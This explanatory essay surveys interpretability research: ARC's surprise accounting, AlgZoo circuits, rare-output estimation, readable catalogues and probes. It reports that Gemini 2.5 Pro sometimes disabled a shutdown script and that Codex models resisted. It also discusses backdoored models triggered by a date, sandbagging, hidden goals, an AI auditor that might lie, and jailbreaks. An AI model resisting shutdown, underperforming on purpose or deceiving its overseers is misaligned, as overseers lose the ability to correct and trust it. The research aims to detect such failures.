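An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second counts the behaviour it leaves to chance.

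ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its two halves read the same inputs, and each half combines them through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final OR gate joins the halves. The gates look random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
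|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, how the AND and OR gates correspond | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so their total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the surprise of each output falls to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

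The third row compares 15 connections in one half with the matching 15 in the other. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. Each pair had an even chance of fitting this pattern, so including it makes the explanation 15 bits longer. The pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to about 78 per cent, barely enough to justify the extra bits.

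The last observation is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. This takes 7 bits for seven pairs of gates, and it completes the explanation. "Not (a and b)" means the same as "not a, or not b", so the two halves always output opposite values. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the final OR gate does too.

To judge whether a shorter explanation might exist, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. ARC built this circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to make the other, so there is no further pattern to find, barring a fluke. For a trained network, ARC compares the total with the bits of optimisation in training. If only one random network in 2⁴⁰ would do the task as well, training has supplied about 40 bits. ARC speaks of *full understanding* when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits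 supplied by training.

This way of scoring also penalises the overly detailed descriptions that causal scrubbing can't reject, because listing a neuron's output for every input takes at least as many bits as it saves. But if a network has memorised unrelated facts, and no explanation has a lower total than a table of them, the table is good enough.

### Networks small enough to explain completely

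AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are *recurrent* networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons:

new activations = max(0, W × old activations + w × new number)

W contains the weights between the neurons, and w contains the weights from the input. After the network receives the last number, a third set of weights turns the activations into one score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. ARC tests the networks on random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

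| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC's hand-built version of the smallest network is the easiest way to see how it works. Call its neurons P and Q. When it reads a number x, it updates them as follows:

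P = max(0, Q − P + x)

Q = max(0, P − Q − x)

P and Q both start at zero. If the first number is 3, P becomes 3 and Q stays at 0. If the second is 5, P becomes 0 − 3 + 5 = 2 and Q is still 0. The first position's score is P − Q = 2 and the second's is Q − P = −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, which held the 3. In general, the two scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second.

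The trained network has the same arrangement of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less exact. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ is larger than a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive multipliers that change with which neurons are active. There are six cases, because x₀ can be positive or negative, and x₁ can be well below it, close to it or well above it. In the four cases where x₀ and x₁ are well apart, the multipliers differ in a direction that can't change the answer. In the other two, both neurons are active and the multipliers have to be almost equal, which they are, to within about 1 part in 2,048.

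That small mismatch is where the errors come from. If a₀ is 2,049 and a₁ is 2,048, for example, the network puts 1 and 1.0002 in the wrong order. To find how often this happens, picture each pair of numbers as a point on a plane. The correct boundary is the line where the numbers are equal, and the network's boundary leaves the centre at a very slightly different angle. Random pairs from a bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the share of a full circle between the two boundaries:

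error rate = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This agrees closely with the measured rate. It took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The explanation takes 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the rough size of four of them, 4 bits for which multiplier is larger in the four easy cases, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities (11 each). It leaves almost nothing unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied that much optimisation, and is therefore fairly comfortable calling this full understanding. But ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so its conclusion is partly a judgement.

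The method was close to brute force, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Even for the 32-parameter network, checking every case would take too many bits. ARC's researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries to treat several similar cases as one. They produced two estimates of the accuracy, one less demanding than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC says it more or less understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

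### The 432-parameter network

With 16 neurons and ten numbers, going through cases is hopeless, so ARC's researchers looked for features, as they would in a larger model. They found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two old activations, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum. With the numbers 4, 9 and 7, this gives:

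| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Neurons 6, 7 and 1 build on these two. Neurons 6 and 1 each compute the largest number with one particular recent position left out, minus the latest number. Leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position held the largest number, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. For 4, 9 and 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9. ARC used this idea in the hand-built version with 22 neurons.

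The trained network doesn't follow the hand-built design closely enough for that design to explain the rest of it. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the design. Even the five descriptions are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons.

A catalogue could therefore report that 5 of the 16 neurons, or 31 per cent, have precise descriptions. But ARC regards the explanation as incomplete because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Sampling is a hard standard to meet here. With 10,000 random sequences, the estimate is typically off by only 0.2 percentage points. This takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic method did equally well. An estimate for one network could be close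 by luck, so the method has to succeed on average over many noisy copies of the network or over networks from separate training runs.

Participants in an online discussion of the problem have found more of the structure. One fitted the activations of four neurons well using only the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that ablating almost any neuron does serious damage, and that the network is always right when every number except the two largest is set to zero, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight. These findings come from observing the network as it runs. A mechanistic estimate would have to derive them from the weights, and the discussion did not produce one.

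ARC argues that large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to explain AlgZoo's networks. That seems right if networks get steadily harder to explain as they get larger. But a tiny network has to use every neuron for several purposes, and Cammarata found that neurons in image networks become more specialised when there are more of them. A large model might therefore find the second-largest number in a way that is easier to explain, though it would also have far more other mechanisms to explain.

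### Starting from untrained networks

ARC has since concentrated on networks with random weights, because it thinks it can later adapt its methods to each step of training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of such a network layer by layer. It starts with the mean, variance and correlations of the inputs, calculates what these become after the first layer, and does the same for each later layer. It also tracks correlations among three or more neurons at a time, up to a limit set by the available computation.

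For a given accuracy, the method's running time grows more slowly than sampling's by a factor equal to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases using less than a hundredth of the computation. Their advantage was even larger for rare outputs. With about as much computation as N sample runs, the method sometimes estimated a probability of 1/(100N) to within 30 per cent, although N runs would probably not produce the event even once.

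These results are strong, but a random network has learned nothing, so it has no mechanism to catalogue. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) reports that the methods also break down as networks get deeper, and describes trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The challenge was a public contest to improve on these methods. Its second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with a budget equivalent to about 65,000 sample runs, and closed in October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

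Training makes the problem harder because it can create the correlations that the layer-by-layer method leaves out. In a wide random network, correlations among many neurons tend to be weak, so ignoring them does little harm. ARC does not expect this to hold even for a network with one hidden layer where only the final weights are trained. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on that case but had not solved it. Its method uses an explanation that it hopes to build up during training. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, as giving the whole approach "a 10% chance or 5% chance" of succeeding "in a game-changing way".

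### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Unlike a mechanistic estimate, a proof can't be wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers and wrote several proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain value. These proofs cover the network's accuracy over all its inputs, whereas Hadad's cover small changes to chosen images.

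Proofs of this kind differ in length and in how close the proven value is to the true accuracy. One extreme is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, cases if each input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The other extreme is to state that accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which needs no work but is useless.

Understanding the mechanism lets us do better than both. Suppose, to simplify, that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof could check that the larger number gets more attention in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and that each of the 64 numbers leads to the right output when copied. That takes 2,080 checks instead of 16.8 million. If the account of the mechanism were wrong, the checks would fail. A short proof with a tight bound is therefore good evidence of understanding,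 no matter who wrote it or how readable it is.

The network won't follow the simple account exactly. It will also put a little attention on the smaller numbers, and the proof has to allow for the worst combined effect of these leftovers. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and 100 small interactions can each shift the score by 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case they subtract 10 points, so the proof can't guarantee that the right answer wins. But if the shifts were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would typically add up to about 1 point, and would overturn the answer roughly once in 1,000 times.

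Fixing the proof would require showing that the unexplained parts aren't aligned, and proving the absence of a pattern is notoriously hard. ARC compares it to the digits of π. Mathematicians expect a tenth of them to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. Gross and colleagues found that the best available bound got looser as the proofs got shorter, and ARC concludes that such guarantees are unworkable for large networks.

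ARC instead assumes that the leftovers have no pattern until someone points one out. Circuit researchers already reason this way. When they explain a curve detector by the simpler curve detectors that feed it, they assume that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere cancels the signal. ARC applied this approach to the same transformer, approximating the leftover terms that the proof had to bound. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven values were.

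The estimate can be badly wrong if there is a pattern nobody has noticed. If training had made the 100 small shifts line up on one rare input, a proof would account for that, but an estimate that treats the shifts like coin tosses would not. Assuming there is no hidden pattern does little harm when estimating a model's typical accuracy, but it is risky when looking for a deliberately concealed failure, because the failure could depend on such a pattern.

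### Comparing 90 per cent with 0.01 per cent

These measures help explain why experts can give such different figures for how much anyone understands. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. According to *Media Monitor*, Hilton responded that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The summary gives no method for Hilton's figure, so it is probably best read as a judgement about scale.

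Both figures could apply to the same network. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons might feed another 1,000, with a million weights between them. If researchers correctly described 1,800 of the 2,000 neurons and worked out why 100 of the weights have the values they do, they would have described 90 per cent of the neurons and explained 0.01 per cent of the weights. Hilton arrived at his number differently, but the example shows how little the first percentage constrains the second.

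The two figures also cover different things. The 90 per cent covers only MLP neurons, taken one at a time, although Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Hilton's figure covers how the leading models work as a whole. By ARC's standard, a description counts only when it helps produce a good estimate of what the network does, and no one has such an estimate even for the 432-parameter network.

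That standard seems too strict to be the only measure of a catalogue. The account of neurons 2 and 4 is correct and would help someone change how the network stores the largest number, but it counts for nothing until the other neurons are explained too. The neuron count is too lenient, since it can approach 100 per cent while the network's behaviour remains unexplained.

An experiment between the two would replace all of a model's neuron activations at once with ones predicted from their descriptions, and measure the rise in loss. Tigges and colleagues did this for single neurons. The result would still depend on sample texts, so ARC would not call it mechanistic. But it would show how much of the model's performance the descriptions account for when used together. Converting the loss into equivalent training computation, as Bushnaq does for autoencoders, would make a poor result harder to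 hide.

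## Using a catalogue that people cannot read

The test replaces all of a model's activations with ones predicted from their descriptions. A language model could make those predictions, so a catalogue could pass even if no person could understand it.

### Too long, too complicated or too unfamiliar

Sometimes every entry in a catalogue is clear, but there are too many to read. Transluce's database has 917,504 descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the reader would still not know how the neurons combine.

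A correct entry can also be impossible to state briefly. Suppose a neuron fires on the names of 500 towns out of a list of 1,000, and those 500 have nothing else in common. Specifying the right set takes about 995 bits, or almost one yes-or-no answer per town, because there are so many ways to choose 500 towns from 1,000. Any correct description is therefore about as long as the list, although every word in it is familiar.

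In other cases, a description would be short if people had the right concept. Nobody had a name for high-low frequency detectors until researchers found them in InceptionV1. Without that concept, someone might have described them with a long list of objects against blurred backgrounds. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, so it may use ideas that no chess player has put into words.

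These problems need different remedies. A search tool can make a long list usable, but it can't shorten the entry about towns or supply a concept the reader lacks.

### Whether it would count as understanding

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that people need a compact description of something before they can meaningfully understand it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand the code. The trained network has millions of weights, and researchers can inspect every one and still not know how the network tells a cat from a dog.

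The argument relies on a comparison between tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves with 100 choices each. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and the rules a short list leaves out still matter a lot. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that deal with the everyday world to be even harder to compress, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, nobody could work out from a general principle that balloons come in rubber or foil, or that clowns often carry them.

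The number of possible games is weak evidence by itself that a game's strategy can't be stated briefly. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 100 piles of up to 999 objects, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible positions. But the winning strategy is just to leave an even number of 1s in every column when the pile sizes are written in binary. Lillicrap and Kording have better evidence, which is that people have written many books about Go without reducing it to instructions. They also point out that networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, are hard to shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and that people can't read even the smaller versions.

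Their argument is stronger against understanding a whole network than against understanding how it does one thing. Nobody could compress an encyclopedia to a page either, but a reader who knows the entries are alphabetical can find the one on balloons. A network's facts might likewise be incompressible even if the mechanism that looks them up is simple. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a useful description would let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. The hand-built curve detectors met a small part of that standard, for one family of neurons. No one has come close for a whole network of that size, although Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may eventually do it, or that a future AI might understand what people can't.

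Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody can work out the worm's behaviour from the diagram alone, even though the worm has only 302 neurons. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't give the strength of each connection or reliably show whether it excites or inhibits. It also omits chemical signals that travel between neurons with no direct connection. Researchers who study artificial networks, by contrast, have the exact value of every weight and can run the network on any input. The worm example is therefore a good reason not to mistake a list of connections for an explanation, but it doesn't show that people would fail if they had all the information. Lillicrap and Kording's example of a trained network is more worrying, because researchers have all the information about the network and still struggle to understand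 it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand networks. They call a concept *alien* if a network relies on it but no explanation could make it intelligible to a person. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and in its weak form, most of it. They offer no arguments for either form, and ask other researchers to make the terms precise and then prove or refute the conjecture.

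Even if the strong form is true, a catalogue could be unreadable in practice, because the conjecture assumes that people have as much time as they need, good explanations and memory aids. A network that took 10,000 years to understand would still count as understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the conjecture to the principle that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, but a person can simulate a network without understanding it. Someone who worked through Llama 3.1 8B with a pencil, at one multiplication per second, would need about 250 years to produce one token and would not know why the model produced it.

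If the weak form is false, researchers will be unable to explain to people most of what networks do, but a computer program might still use explanations that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about a world that depends on knowledge no human has. Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, worries similarly about solutions in physics that no physicist understands. Physicists can at least build an experiment and see whether it works. People often want an explanation of an AI system because they can't run the test they need, for example when a failure would happen only once in a trillion uses.

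### ARC's plan to use explanations without reading them

The Alignment Research Center hopes to find explanations that a computer can use, and does not expect people to be able to read them. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, restated the plan in August when he came back as executive director:

1. Find a mechanistic explanation of why a model does well in training, using gradient descent, the same method of gradual automatic adjustment that trains the model.
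2. Use the explanation to predict how the model will behave in conditions that training did not cover.
3. Train the model against those predictions, so that it improves on situations nobody can reproduce in the lab.

In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes an explanation of this kind as a formal object that researchers feed into an algorithm. It might be a particular way of splitting up a weight matrix, and no one would have to understand it.

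Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it news articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice that other details were wrong, such as the name of the president. They could instead randomise the details they were unsure about, in the hope that at least a few of the resulting articles would be convincing. An algorithm that found the neurons checking these clues could estimate how often all of them would fire together, even if nobody ever found an article that fooled the model. Training could then reduce the estimate:

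new training loss = usual loss + λ × estimated probability of misbehaviour

where λ sets how much weight to give the second term.

The output would be a number, not a statement about the model's goals. Christiano explains this with a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays below its full strength. ARC's method would never report that the program is doing this. But its estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in those games, because the explanation includes whatever the program does to win when it plays at full strength. People could similarly ask how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would find something badly wrong. Christiano acknowledges that this would miss anything the investigators would miss.

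One reader of his post objected that nothing in a model's weights determines which behaviour counts as aligned with what people want. That seems right, so people would still have to write the question carefully even if they never read the explanation.

Christiano's plan depends on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have explanations good enough for mechanistic estimates. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. People have found and explained thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand, so he hopes that researchers can use gradient descent to explain what it has found. He gives this bet less than even odds.

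The history of mathematics supports the first bet better than the second. Some explanations took centuries to find, and the things mathematicians have explained are tiny compared with a model with trillions of parameters. Christiano accepts that the comparison is a big extrapolation, and ARC is prepared to abandon any method if the compute it needs grows faster than the compute needed for training.

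He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do the work of ARC's researchers. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from people. Allowing for the chance of failure, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work would lower this risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the approach is going to fail. ARC still has no method that can explain the small AlgZoo networks.

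### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the closest test of the plan on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they picked a token and asked how often it would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which that happened with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simple sampling would almost always find nothing. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each source.

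They tried two approaches. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for how much more likely the search made those inputs. If an input is 10,000 times as likely in the search as in the original text, each success with it counts as 1/10,000 of a success. The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses the model's activations and doesn't need to find any inputs that produce the token.

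The best extrapolation method splits the final activations from each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs. Suppose the network outputs the target token exactly when both parts are high. In 1,000 runs, the first part is high twice and the second part three times, but never in the same run. Pairing every first part with every second part gives a million combinations, of which 2 × 3 = 6 produce the target token, so the estimated probability is 6 in a million. This works if the two parts are independent. If something in the network prevents them from being high together, the estimate will be too large.

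Both approaches beat simple sampling, but importance sampling did better than extrapolation. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that looking inside a network will help, but the extrapolation method uses only the activations at the end of the network and includes no account of how earlier layers produced them. It therefore tests a simple statistical assumption more than the value of a catalogue.

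Searching for examples also can't work in some cases. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability of any particular result as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. If a model behaved badly only when such a function gave a particular output, a search for examples would miss the behaviour, but a method that used the network's structure might still detect it.

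The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers score errors. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, Wu and Hilton's score is

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this adjustment uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu tested the same models with a score that stays finite at zero, and found that importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

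They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a set of possible activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of them, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, the older extrapolation method did better because its estimates tended to be too high.

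Someone checking for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates, but a method that flags every model would be useless. The new method also has to assume a shape for the distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some large underestimates to that assumption. Even the values treated as true are imprecise for the least likely tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

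There is less evidence about training against an estimate. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used ARC's layer-by-layer method to train a small network, with layers 8 neurons wide, to copy another with layers 16 neurons wide, without running any examples through either. The copy learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this is because their estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the copy becomes less random as it learns.

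Training can also lower the loss by making the estimate too low, without making the model less likely to misbehave. A method that is accurate on ordinary models might therefore fail on models trained to score well on it. ARC would have to keep improving the explanation as the model changed, and no experiment has tested whether it can do so with a trained language model.

### Building simpler descriptions on top of detailed ones

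People may not need to read most of a catalogue if they can build a shorter, higher-level description on top of it, as Olah proposes in "Interpretability Dreams". They would mostly use that description and look at individual features when they needed to check it.

The simplest higher-level description is a *feature family*, a group of features that differ in one or two respects. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 differ mainly in orientation. Some language models seem to have neurons that each respond to one token in one language. If a model had such a neuron for each of 1,000 words in each of 20 languages, a single line could describe all 20,000. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand without reading every record because they know how it is organised.

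Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such shortcuts will help much, at least for brains. We can describe a gas well by its temperature and pressure, despite its enormous number of atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. But each neuron in a brain may be unique and reflect everything the animal has learned. Artificial networks also learn a great deal of arbitrary information, so the objection applies to them too.

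Feature families partly solve this problem because neurons in the same family are nearly interchangeable once we account for how they vary. But grouping neurons into families would not shorten the entry about 500 unrelated towns. Most of Olah's examples come from image models, and he expected superposition to hide similar structure in language models. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in language models have one main function, researchers could now look for families among them directly.

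A detailed catalogue would also help people find where a simple description fails. If someone checked 300 of the 20,000 word neurons at random and all of them fitted the description, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the whole family were exceptions. That is good enough for a general account of the model, but it still allows for almost 200 exceptions, and one of them might matter for safety. Olah similarly points out that the simple law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature breaks down when the gas condenses into a liquid, and that predicting when this will happen takes a theory of the molecules.

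### Asking an AI system to read the catalogue

Another option is to let an AI system read the whole catalogue and answer people's questions about it. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, built something similar for the fruit fly brain. The brain has about 140,000 neurons, which biologists group into about 9,000 cell types. About 80 per cent of the cell types connect to one another within five steps, which creates far too many routes for a person to follow.

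Yin and Cardona first used language models to search the literature and extract descriptions of 411 cell types from 1,966 papers. For each of the 9,000 types, they then gave a language model the type's connections and the known functions of the types it connects to, and asked what the type does. They also asked for accounts of larger circuits. A person can trace each claim about a circuit to claims about cell types, and from there to particular connections and published experiments, and so check one claim without reading the rest.

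They tested the answers in three ways:

- **Hiding known answers.** For 488 cell types whose function was known, they withheld that function and compared the model's answer with it. The answers resembled the published description of the right cell type more than descriptions of other types, but the typical difference was only 0.088 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.
- **Hiding names.** Replacing the names of the cell types with dummy names made the answers only slightly worse, while removing the functions of neighbouring types did much more harm. The model was therefore using the information it received, and not just remembering papers about the cell types.
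- **Waiting for new results.** After the model's release, a new study found that one type of visual neuron responds more strongly when a fly's antennae are missing. The model had already inferred that other senses suppress this neuron, and had named one of the cell types responsible.

The last result is impressive, but it is a single case. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. When Yin and Cardona withheld most of the useful information, a good description of a well-known motion detector scored 0.55, while a vague description that missed a cell type's role in helping the fly extend its mouthparts to feed scored 0.40.

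Researchers could check answers about an artificial network much more quickly, because they can run experiments on it immediately. Suppose an AI reader claims that a model needs 40 particular neurons to name the London boroughs but not to name the districts of Paris. Researchers can ablate those neurons and ask the model for both lists. They could also shuffle the descriptions, as Chen did, to see whether the reader's answers get worse, or test the reader on a network with a hidden mechanism that they already know.

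Claims that something is absent are much harder to check. If the reader reports that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, there is nothing to ablate. The reader might have missed the mechanism, or the catalogue might not have an entry for it. An untrustworthy reader could also answer every test question correctly and lie about the one that matters. Using several AI readers would help only if they didn't share blind spots or reasons to lie.

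Olah would rather have people do the analysis if they can, for similar reasons. If AI audits AI, people have to decide whether to trust the auditor, and it might fail in the same cases as other safety methods. He also admits to an aesthetic objection, and compares relying on AI to the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Computers proved the theorem by checking more cases than a person could follow. But a proof has an advantage over most catalogues, because a fairly simple program can check every step. Compact proofs give explanations of neural networks the same advantage, but so far only for very small networks.

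Olah's compromise is for AI to speed up the work while people verify the important parts. People would need to know which parts are important before they have read the catalogue. They can easily start with the entries that an answer depends on, but they would also have to look for relevant entries that the AI reader left out.

### Teaching people new concepts

When an entry uses an unfamiliar concept, people may be able to learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. They extracted concepts from inside the program and looked for chess positions that illustrated each one. They taught a concept through puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody had to put it into words.

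Four top grandmasters took part. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four got better at solving the puzzles after the learning phase. In the version published in the journal PNAS, Schut and colleagues (2025) describe the study as preliminary and say the concepts are at the frontier of human understanding.

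Four people are too few to establish much. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Practice with this kind of puzzle could make that outcome more likely. The players also saw only concepts that had passed the earlier steps of the method, so the result is weak evidence of what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

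Still, the study is some evidence that a concept can be new to the best human players without being alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. It also suggests that a catalogue entry could teach by example when nobody can write a good description. A grandmaster may find the right move without being able to explain the idea behind it. Similarly, a researcher could test a reader of the catalogue by asking them to predict when a feature will be active on new inputs.

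Teaching is slow, however. The grandmasters already had years of training in chess, and few people have comparable experience with the inside of a language model. Even if a person could learn one new concept an hour, 10,000 concepts would take about five years of full-time study. Teaching is therefore more useful for the few concepts that many other entries depend on than for the whole catalogue.

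## Judging whether the catalogue was worth making

Making a catalogue takes money and research time that could go into simpler methods. To find out whether it was worth making, researchers can pick a task that matters outside interpretability research, such as spotting harmful requests, and give it to two teams with the same time, data and computing power. One team uses the catalogue and the other uses the best simpler method. The difference in their results is what the catalogue added.

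Critics were asking for comparisons like this by 2024. *EIS XIII*, a commentary on Anthropic's work, argued that recent research by Marks and others gave early evidence that sparse autoencoders could help with practical tasks, but that Anthropic's own research had yet to show they were more useful to engineers than simpler methods. Templeton and colleagues had found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, unsafe code and power seeking, but wrote that they had not shown that any feature was useful for safety.

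### Choosing the simpler method

A catalogue can look good because the method it is compared with is weak. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoder features help detect concepts in a model's activations. The features did better than simple methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team says it was repeatedly misled by promising early results that disappeared once it worked harder on the simple methods.

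The usual alternative for detecting something is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation in a layer by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means "yes". Training a probe takes little compute, but someone has to supply labelled examples. A probe is therefore a fair comparison when people know what they are looking for, but not when they want to discover something unexpected.

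The simplest ways to explain a model's odd behaviour are to read what it writes and to change its prompt. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, in which it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not hold for every model. But to be worth using on this problem, a catalogue would have to do better than a few hours of reading and prompting.

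Searching the training data is another strong alternative to using the catalogue. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged other teams to find it. Google DeepMind notes that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search, because the dataset given to the teams included some obviously suspicious training documents. A team using learned features should compete against one with a good search tool, unless the catalogue is meant for outside auditors who won't see the data.

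### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of sparse autoencoders and linear probes for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests included a *jailbreak*, which is extra text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training.

Each detector was trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 1,014 similar ones and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters without carrying it out.

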